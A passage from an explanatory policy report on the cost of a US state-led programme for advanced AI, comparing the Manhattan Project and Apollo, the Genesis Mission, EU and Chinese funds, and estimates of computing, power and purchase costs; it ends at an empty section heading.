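# What national mobilization for advanced AI would cost and who would bear it

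## What would national mobilization for AI involve?

National mobilization is a government's deliberate redirection of money, people, equipment and legal powers to one national goal. Governments have mostly mobilized for war, and occasionally for a large technical goal in peacetime. Since 2024, American officials, advisers and commentators have proposed mobilizing for advanced artificial intelligence. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, or superintelligence, which is AI that can do it far better. Their proposals range from research grants to state ownership of the companies. Each would be a state-led AI programme, meaning one that a government funds, directs or owns, whether or not companies do the work.

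Mobilization costs more than the sum in the budget. Economists call the value of the best alternative use of a resource its opportunity cost. If the US Energy Department gives $60 million to a project on AI and nuclear reactors, the opportunity cost is the best other research the money could have funded. "Guns versus butter" applies the same idea to a whole country. When workers and factories are already busy, producing more for strategic aims leaves less for civilian needs. The trade-off is milder in a country with idle workers and factories, as the United States had in 1940. For AI, the scarce resources are engineers, electricity and compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models). A chip factory takes years to build, even if Congress approves the money in a week.

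Most comparisons for AI mobilization come from two American programmes. One is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, with laboratories and factories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford. Companies such as DuPont built and operated government-owned plants.

President John F. Kennedy proposed the Apollo programme to Congress in May 1961, and it first landed people on the Moon in July 1969. NASA, a civilian agency, ran it publicly with money that Congress approved each year, and private contractors built most of the hardware. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost roughly 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today.

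### From research grants to state ownership

The proposals differ mainly in how much control the state takes. The table puts them in that order.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Taxpayers, with some contributions from companies | Mostly the universities, companies and laboratories that do the work | Agencies choose the projects; researchers run them |
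| Priority access to chips and power | The state pays for what it orders; other customers wait | Developers keep their models | Officials rank the orders |
| One consolidated project | Taxpayers, through Congress | Unsettled; contracts would divide it between the state and the firms | A government chain of command |
| Public developer or nationalization | Taxpayers, who also compensate shareholders | The state | The state |

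The United States already has a programme of the first kind. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI for scientific research, by executive order on 24 November 2025. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Energy Secretary runs a shared platform that gives researchers high-performance computing, including the national laboratories' supercomputers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described the mission in terms of mobilization, saying in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that America's greatest scientific achievements "have been born of national mobilizations".

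The $5 billion is a total of federal commitments from more than 15 agencies, and much of it seems to be redirected science funding. Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, placed the announcement within a wider push to steer federal science funding toward AI. The American Institute of Physics reported some of the commitments in *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026): over $250 million from the Energy Department for research awards, over $200 million from the Pentagon for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027, and perhaps $100 million from NASA over several years. Those come to about $1.85 billion. Congress had not yet passed spending bills for fiscal 2027, the year of the largest commitment. Companies and other partners pledged a further $800 million or more, according to the Department of Energy (2026), but not all of that is cash. Google's share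 was $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits.

On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy named the first 278 Genesis Mission projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that about $293 million is available for research. That averages roughly $1 million a project. The largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to Prometheus, a project under Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve the development time and operating costs of reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Selection only opened negotiations, and the department kept the right to withdraw before paying anything.

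The Genesis research teams apply AI to problems such as childhood cancer, the power grid and weapons components, using advanced models from industry partners. None of them is trying to build AGI. Officials have compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but its total funding over several years is about a twentieth of what either program would cost in a single year if it took the same share of the economy today.

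A second form leaves the research to companies and moves them up the queue. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president give priority to government orders and direct some industrial production. A supplier with a priority order must fill it before its ordinary ones. For AI this could mean that a favoured developer gets chips, transformers or turbines ahead of a hospital group or a rival firm. The budget would record only the purchases. The delay would fall on everyone further back, which makes this a good example of a gap between who hands over the money and who ends up bearing the cost. (Economists call the latter the incidence of a cost.)

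Governments can also favour AI over other users of land and power in gentler ways. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists among its AI measures a July 2025 order that speeds up federal permits for data centres. The nuclear weapons agency has also chosen a contractor for an AI data centre and energy project at its Savannah River site, a former bomb-material plant.

The best-known official proposal combines priority for AI supplies with a single national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot spend money or issue orders, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). It asked Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre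 companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The proposal thus resembled a very large procurement programme more than a government laboratory, and the commission did not say what it would cost.

In *The Project*, chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected something like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government, rather than outright state ownership. Companies could later sell civilian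 applications, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build airliners.

He bases his expectation of such an abrupt change on two precedents. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs in a 1939 letter, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941. In March 2020, Congress went from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of national output. Both cases show that the US government can start late and then move very fast. But both followed a shock that nobody could dispute, and they don't establish that the government will do the same for AI.

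Chessen, a technology policy fellow at RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's former chief AI officer, also want a national programme, but a civilian and public one modelled on Apollo. It would pay for research on safety and on technical approaches that companies neglect, as well as AI education, help for small businesses, shared data and new power plants. Private developers would keep building models, and the state would spend much of its money on getting people to use AI well.

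State ownership is the most extreme option. A government could nationalize a private company by taking over its ownership or control, or it could found its own developer. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so taxpayers would have to buy out the shareholders on top of paying for new chips. A president would probably also need authorization from Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority. There is no working model to copy, as no national government was known to operate a frontier AI effort when Bostrom (2025) surveyed the options in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*.

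### What Washington had done by late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration took three steps in quick succession, all using the term "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies must use it in websites, reports and official letters, but need not revise existing contracts, grants or regulations. The legal definition is unchanged, so "super intelligence" covers the same technologies that the law already called artificial intelligence. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, which could matter more than the new name because a legal definition determines which systems a rule or budget line covers.

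The same day the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with the White House. Each company accepted responsibility for the safety of its own models and promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that confirms the monitoring works
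- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

This is close to the opposite of mobilization. The companies keep their models and money, make their own decisions, and presumably pay for the audits. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance said at the time that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. An earlier Trump order, due for publication in the Federal Register (2026) on 5 June, had already made it US policy to promote AI innovation and security "by working collaboratively with the private sector".

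On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he named four officials to lead it but did not say what powers it would have.

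So far, little has changed except the name. Vincent (2026) explained in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a president cannot appropriate money by executive order, and that the new terminology alters no AI regulation unless Congress legislates. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its head said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The White House's new SI website leads with the Genesis Mission, which was already ten months old when the name changed. A tally of American mobilization costs should therefore count Genesis only once and enter the September order at zero. The Force could still become important if Congress or the president gives it a budget or the power to direct agencies.

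### Europe and China

The European Union has chosen to pay for part of the hardware. Its "gigafactories" are computing centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, where European companies and researchers could train models. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four of them in February 2025. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centres for about €30 billion, according to the Xinhua report *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Under the Commission's design, private investors supply most of the money and run the centres, while the EU and member states supply the rest. Public bodies choose the sites and set conditions of access but do not direct what users build there.

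China's central government works largely through state investment funds, which buy stakes in companies. The third round of its semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and its owners include the finance ministry and large state banks. A separate AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). That March, the planning agency announced a venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which it expected to draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years. These amounts can't be added together to get a Chinese AI budget, because the semiconductor fund is an investor in the AI fund, the trillion yuan includes money that Beijing hopes to attract from local governments and private investors, and much of the total will go to things other than AI. The state ends up owning part of many firms,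 but their managers still make most of the technical decisions.

### Why mobilize, and why not

The case for national mobilization usually starts from rivalry between countries. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a military conflict, and that the United States must therefore pool its scientists and chips before China does. Chessen and Martell also want their country to lead, but they doubt that it should compete this way, because China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, is good at building power stations and data centres at enormous scale. They also expect AGI to behave less like a single wonder weapon than like electricity or computing, where the advantage goes to the country that uses the technology most widely. Concentrating resources makes sense, even with great sacrifices, if one breakthrough confers a lasting lead,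 but if the gains come from use across the economy, a project that takes chips and engineers away from everyone else would weaken the lead it was meant to secure.

The security argument is less speculative. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of a foreign intelligence service, so he would bring in government vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. The controls in the September accord guard mainly against misbehaving models and dangerous uses, which leaves the risk of theft largely unaddressed. But a state can impose security without paying for the research or owning the result, as states already do with private firms that make weapons.

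Another argument for mobilization is control of a dangerous technology. Competing companies have reason to hurry, because one that pauses to fix a safety problem may fall behind. A single project, Aschenbrenner writes, could "spend some of our lead" on caution. He adds that nobody should want a chief executive in sole command of the most powerful weapon in existence, because elected governments, unlike companies, have laws and courts developed over centuries to govern such power. He admits he has no confidence that a government project would be competent, but thinks leaving AI development to startups would be worse.

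Rebecca Gibbons, who writes on nuclear policy, shares the worry about lone decision-makers, but her account of nuclear command suggests that government control might not resolve it. The American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. Moving superintelligence into the same chain of command could replace one powerful individual with another. Gibbons also argues that a bomb does damage when a leader orders its use, whereas an AI model may do so after its release, through the actions of many people whom the developer never meets. Securing the laboratory would address only part of that danger. She wants the government to have time to prepare for the threats, and a programme "dedicated to racing" would work against that.

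The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project comparison on other grounds. He argued in the *Financial Times* on 2 October 2026 that the atomic bomb came out of a state project run by scientists, soldiers and officials, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by technology companies' cash and more recently by Wall Street. When the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe, he wrote, people immediately suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their own position. The newspaper *Al Bayan* carried the article in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". Tooze's newsletter *Against historic normalization* (2026) quotes the article and adds a colleague's practical point that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

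This is a strong argument against using the Manhattan Project as a template, because Groves did not have to deal with shareholders and creditors who had already staked fortunes on the bomb. It is a weaker argument against mobilization itself, since a reader who accepts Tooze's description of greed and fragile finance could reasonably conclude that the state should take over.

The most developed alternative is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for open global investment, in which one or more companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would set the safety rules. The host could still block a product, halt development or insist on vetting staff, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. In one version, the shares carry different voting rights and no single country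 may hold more than about 20 percent. Bostrom thinks this would be easier to reach than a new international body because today's arrangement is already fairly close to it. He also hopes that rivals who own part of the first AGI will be less inclined to race against it or sabotage it.

Bostrom's argument about fairness is partly arithmetical. Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity, so a nationalized American project would exclude the other 95.8 percent. He compares nationalization with stock market ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans held equal stakes and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which by this measure is very unequal but less so than ownership by Americans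 alone.

The comparison assumes that ownership of the AI company would follow the same pattern as share ownership in general, but founders and early investors could easily hold much more. The comparison also looks different within the United States, where, by Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares. An American household with no investments would have a claim on a nationalized project, along with a share of the tax bill. Under open global investment, it would own nothing directly and would depend on the government to tax the profits and spend the proceeds well. The household might help fund the company anyway, since Bostrom's single-company version allows for subsidies and tax breaks to help the chosen firm get ahead.

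## How much would it cost?

The congressional commission that called for an AGI project in 2024 gave no price, and Aschenbrenner wrote only of trillions of dollars. Most other estimates start with the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project or Apollo used and apply it to today's economy. But published shares for the same programme differ by a factor of two, a gap of more than $100 billion a year at today's scale.

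### What the bomb and the Moon landings cost

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the total through 1946 at $2.2 billion.

These sums are hard to convert into modern money. Brookings gets $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The Congressional Research Service gets almost the same number in 2008 dollars, even though it starts from a larger sum and covers twelve more years of inflation, so the two must have used different price indexes. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses an index of labour costs, because most of the work was construction, and arrives at $30 billion in 2012 dollars. A fair range for today is $30–50 billion, the range given in the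 Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. None of these totals includes the later clean-up of the sites.

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's total was $19.4 billion. Most of the difference seems to be ground facilities, salaries and overhead, which the society counts at $5.2 billion. Adding the Gemini flights and preparatory robotic probes brings the cost of the lunar effort to $338 billion in 2025 dollars.

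Adjusting Apollo's cost for inflation shows what the same rockets would cost at today's prices. Its share of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's annual output) shows how much of the country's capacity the programme took. The two measures differ widely because the American economy has grown so much. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's peak cost at about $42 billion a year in inflation-adjusted dollars, which would be 0.13 percent of today's output of about $32 trillion. In 1966 Apollo took 0.4 percent of output, and the same share today would be nearly $130 billion. The share is the better measure of how large a sacrifice the country made, though neither measure accounts for the price of chips.

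The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years. Some sources give 0.9 percent for the Manhattan Project. For example, an investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, lists that figure as peak single-year spending. But the $36 billion in 2025 dollars behind it is the cost of the entire project, which was $2 billion at the time, or 0.9 percent of 1945 American output of about $228 billion. The post's 0.7 percent for Apollo does cover a single year, so its table makes the Manhattan Project look like the larger effort. Measured the same way, Apollo's total cost would be about 3 percent of one year's output. The 0.9 percent figure is sound as a measure of total cost, but using it in an annual budget would roughly double the estimate.

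Brookings puts the project's peak year at 1944, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at 1946. The earlier date is more likely, because the Congressional Research Service also puts the project at 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year. That share can equal 0.4 percent of GDP only if federal spending was around 40 percent of GDP, as it was in 1944. By fiscal 1946, federal spending had dropped to about 25 percent of GDP.

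Some estimates also use NASA's whole budget, 0.8 percent of GDP, as the cost of Apollo. NASA spent about $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, but only $3.0 billion of that went to Apollo. The rest went to other work, such as weather satellites and aircraft research. An "Apollo-sized" AI programme could therefore mean about $130 billion a year, or about $250 billion if the figure includes the rest of NASA.

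| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars of the time | $1.9–2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Today's prices | $30–50 billion | $309 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) |
| The same peak share today | about $130 billion a year | about $130 billion a year (all of NASA: about $250 billion) |
| Whole cost at the same share of GDP today | about $290 billion | about $1 trillion |

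The last figure for Apollo comes from Dreier's dataset *Project Apollo 1960–1973*, which estimates that the programme would have cost $655 billion if it had taken the same share of the 2020 economy. The economy has grown by about half since 2020, without adjusting for inflation.

The Manhattan Project's spending is a better guide to AI than the Moon landing's in terms of what the money bought. The enrichment plants and other facilities at Oak Ridge took 63 percent of the money, the plutonium works at Hanford 21 percent, and the laboratory at Los Alamos 4 percent. Wellerstein calculates that 73 percent of all spending went on plant rather than operations, and concludes that the project was more industrial production than research. An AI programme would also spend most of its money on buildings full of machines, but AI servers don't last nearly as long as Hanford's first reactor, which started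 in 1944 and was still making plutonium in the 1960s.

### From dollars to computing

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, tried to work out what an effort on this scale would buy. They wrote it in July 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and costs. With American output then at about $30.5 trillion, the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent came to $122 billion a year and NASA's 0.8 percent to $244 billion. They assumed that the government would spend the larger sum for three years and then use all the chips together to train one model for 100 days. Their formula is:

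0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The answer is in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that a computer does when it trains a model. The steps are as follows.

1. Hardware takes 80 percent of the budget, or $195 billion a year.
2. A dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. Three years of purchases therefore equal 3.99 years at first-year prices, or about $779 billion worth.
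3. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Berg and Ho use as their standard, provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar. The whole stock of chips could then do 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
4. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
5. In practice chips achieve about 40 percent of their theoretical speed during training, which cuts the total to 5.9 × 10²⁸.
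6. Working with less precise 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed, giving 1.2 × 10²⁹.

That is nearly 6,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Berg and Ho say about 10,000 times, which fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ better. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the training compute would be half as large.

Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers and supposing that the government took over the use of nearly all the chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and, they say, about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The steps above give closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP for that many H100s, but the difference matters little for an estimate this rough. A more serious problem is that a buyer spending an extra $244 billion a year would push up chip prices, while the formula keeps them on their downward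 trend. Berg and Ho acknowledge this, and also that a war over Taiwan could cut off supply.

The government would spend a total of $732 billion on the machine over three years. If the chips last four years, the 100-day training run would use about 7 percent of their working life, worth roughly $50 billion. The rest of the money would be well spent only if the government had useful work for the machine before and after the run.

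### The power estimate is probably too low

Berg and Ho conclude that electricity would not hold the project back. They estimate it would need 7.4 gigawatts, about the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant, and note that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts comes from multiplying the equipment's power rating by 0.4, the same 40 percent used in step 5. But a chip that does 40 percent of its theoretical arithmetic uses more than 40 percent of its rated power, because it spends much of its time moving data or waiting for other chips, which also takes a good deal of electricity. Without the multiplication, the estimate is 18.5 gigawatts, more than three times New York City's average consumption. The true draw would be between the two figures, most likely in the upper half of that range, and the grid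 connection has to handle the peaks.

The cost of real data centres also supports the higher figure of 18.5 gigawatts. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, 18.5 gigawatts would cost $703 billion, very close to the $732 billion in the three-year budget, while 7.4 gigawatts would cost $281 billion and leave $451 billion unexplained. The match is partly luck, since chip prices and efficiency have both changed since July 2025. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a lower figure of 5 gigawatts for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but that is for 2030, when chips should need less power for the same work.

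The correction hardly changes the cost, but it does change the timetable. Berg and Ho price the gas plants for 7.4 gigawatts at about $8 billion, so plants for 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, less than 3 percent of the budget. But the gas plants planned for 2027 would supply less than half of the 18.5 gigawatts, and Epoch AI had earlier found that power plants above 3 gigawatts take about five years to build. The project could therefore have its chips well before it had enough power to run them all.

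### What companies already spend

When Berg and Ho wrote, $244 billion a year was an extraordinary amount to spend on AI hardware. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had over $210 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power equipment), according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned $720–740 billion for the year. A programme with NASA's peak share of the economy would cost about a third of that annual total, and one with the Manhattan Project's share about a sixth.

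The investment firm Apollo Global Management's *How Much Is $646 Billion?* put an earlier, lower forecast at about 2 percent of American GDP. Current plans come to about 2.3 percent, or four-fifths of what the United States spent on defence in 2025. Private companies have therefore already passed the peak of both historical programmes as a share of the economy. Neither programme had private rivals doing the same work at its peak.

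The $720–740 billion total is an imperfect measure of American AI spending. It includes data centres in other countries and equipment that runs ordinary websites, email and advertising. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. The total also leaves out some AI projects that the companies will rent. Meta owns only 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they open. Finally, the total covers only four firms. A TrendForce forecast for nine American and Chinese companies, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, comes to $957 billion for 2026.

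Private spending is still rising fast. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend a combined $1 trillion or so in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown in AI. A state programme of $130 billion a year would then equal about an eighth of their spending, and a smaller share of all private spending. By the time Congress votes on it, a proposal that seemed extremely ambitious in 2024 may seem like a modest addition to what companies already spend.

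### Three possible bills

The cost to the state depends mostly on whether it adds to existing AI companies' spending, sets up its own developer alongside them, or buys them.

The estimates below use Epoch AI's figures of $38 billion per gigawatt for construction and $0.9 billion a year for running costs. They also assume that 65 percent of construction spending goes on servers and networking equipment, as it did at Google in the third quarter. Google expects that equipment to last six years, while Berg and Ho write chips off over four, so the yearly replacement cost is given as a range. None of the figures includes an overrun, although the atomic bomb cost five times Vannevar Bush's first guess of $400 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. They also exclude the cost of protecting the sites against foreign spies.

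**A top-up to private spending.** Suppose the government pays companies 0.4 percent of GDP, about $130 billion a year, for three years to build more data centres. The gross cost is $390 billion, which buys about 10 gigawatts of capacity. After that, running the sites and replacing worn-out or outdated equipment costs $50–75 billion a year. The companies might pay this themselves if the data centres earned enough.

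How much computing this adds depends on what the companies would have built anyway. If half of the money goes to data centres they would have built without it, the real addition is 5 gigawatts, and taxpayers have paid $2 for every extra dollar of investment. The other half would be a windfall for the companies' shareholders. Half is only an illustration, and there is evidence that the addition could be larger or smaller. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, so they may soon want to build more than they can comfortably afford. In that case public money would add a lot. But Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. If factories and power companies can't deliver more, a subsidy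 mostly raises prices. Over the first year or two, when queues for equipment are long, the addition could easily be less than half.

The best guide to the cost of a separate state developer is a company that only develops AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this spending is on capacity that cloud companies own, so adding it to the $720–740 billion would count some of the same machines twice.

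A state developer could rent in the same way. If it built its own data centres instead, $40 billion a year would be enough to sustain 5 gigawatts or a little more. Five gigawatts would cost $190 billion at the start and then $25–35 billion a year for running costs and replacements, excluding salaries. The ten-year total would be about $360 billion if all the equipment were replaced once. If the equipment lasted only four years, it would have to be replaced twice, and the total would be about $480 billion, less than half of it spent before the data centres opened.

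This estimate may be too high or too low. Anthropic uses a large part of its computing to serve paying customers, so a government laboratory that only did research could manage with less, though it would have no sales to offset its costs. But Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year, and one more year at that pace would take it to about $160 billion. A state developer that matched the company in 2026 and then kept a level budget would fall behind almost immediately, so to keep up, Congress would have to increase funding at a pace set by other developers.

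**Buying the companies.** The main cost of this option is the purchase price. Private investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at $183 billion that September, and both companies have grown several times over by most measures since. A reasonable working assumption is $1 trillion for one leading developer, which is about 3 percent of a year's GDP, and each further trillion would add the same share. Buyers of whole companies usually pay above the market price, and a 30 percent premium would raise the total to $1.3 trillion. A bare majority of the voting shares might cost half as much, but it would leave minority shareholders who could sue.

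Seizing a company would not cost the government much less than buying it, because the Constitution requires just compensation. The developers also rent much of their computing, so to own the data centres as well, the government would need to acquire the cloud companies. Amazon, Google's parent, Meta and Microsoft were together worth more than $10 trillion at the end of 2025, which is about a third of the country's annual output and more than any plausible American budget could cover.

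Most of the purchase is a transfer, in which taxpayers hand over cash or government bonds and receive shares of equal value. It adds no chips, power stations or researchers to what the country already has. If the company keeps its value, the public is no poorer, and the state could later sell the shares. The real cost is the value that the takeover destroys, which could be large. An AI company's worth lies mostly in its staff, who can resign, and in its customers, many of them abroad, who may not want a supplier owned by the American government. Berg and Ho estimated that combining the country's computing under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much as before, even with no new chips. The government might get most of that gain through a merger or a contract, without buying shares.

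| | Gross cost in the first three years | Yearly cost afterwards | New computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up of 0.4% of GDP a year | $390 billion | $50–75 billion, perhaps paid by the companies | 5 gigawatts if half the money replaces private spending; 10 at most |
| State developer with 5 gigawatts | about $205 billion, before salaries | $25–35 billion, more if it keeps up with rivals | 5 gigawatts at most |
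| Purchase of one $1 trillion developer | $1–1.3 trillion, plus any operating losses | the company's costs, less its sales | none |

The state developer costs the least only because it is the smallest. It costs about the same per gigawatt as the top-up, and its chips would come from the same limited supply. If suppliers could not expand in time, each gigawatt for the state would mean one less for a company, and the figures in the last column would fall towards zero for all three.

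### Does the size of the budget still matter?

All of this assumes that more chips are worth having. Belfield stated that assumption in 2024, when he proposed that the United States and its allies build frontier models together. His scenarios depend on computing power continuing to drive progress, and he wrote that significant improvements in algorithms, which have since occurred, would make those scenarios "much less motivating".

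The cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which compares the cheapest ways to reach set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. A 75 percent score on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about fivefold a year two years later.

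These are prices for using models, and a lower price doesn't always mean a lower cost. Nils Lehr, an economist commenting under the article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. At the reported rate, a task that costs an agency $100 million this year might cost $8 million next year. Even if the true rate were half as fast, a government that mainly wants to use AI in hospitals, schools and tax offices would have little reason to buy a huge stock of computing power early.

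Waiting for a capability to become cheap doesn't help a government that wants to be first, because its rivals will have it by then too. But spending early buys less computing, because chips keep improving. By Berg and Ho's formula, a government that waited and spent all $732 billion in the third year would get 27 percent more computing than one that spread the money evenly.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The company's chief science officer disclosed this in December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with it. Berg and Ho's hypothetical run is 1,200 times larger than 10²⁶ FLOP. At their prices, and assuming the chips last four years, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $56 million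 in machine time. That is less than a day's spending for a company with a computing bill of almost $40 billion a year.

A frontier model costs more than $56 million, because developers spend far more than that on failed experiments, small-scale tests of ideas and serving customers. The disclosure also covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more computing power, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that computing remains an important foundation of AI research even though much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects AI systems to take over more of that research, so that progress could speed up without much larger training runs.

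The case for trying to win by building one enormous machine for one enormous training run, the plan that Berg and Ho costed, is weakened most. The case for size is better if the government wants to run thousands of experiments at once, or millions of AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million advanced AI agents working at the same time, and whoever owned more of those chips could run more agents. That is a reason to pay for computing in instalments as uses for it appear, and the state could stop paying if they didn't.

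Better algorithms also make a lead harder to keep. Few countries can build a frontier model that needs $700 billion of equipment, but if it needs a good method and 10²⁶ operations, anyone who learns the method can build one for a small fraction of that amount. The taxpayers who funded the first version will then have paid for a lead of uncertain length.

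## How far might the bill exceed the estimate?

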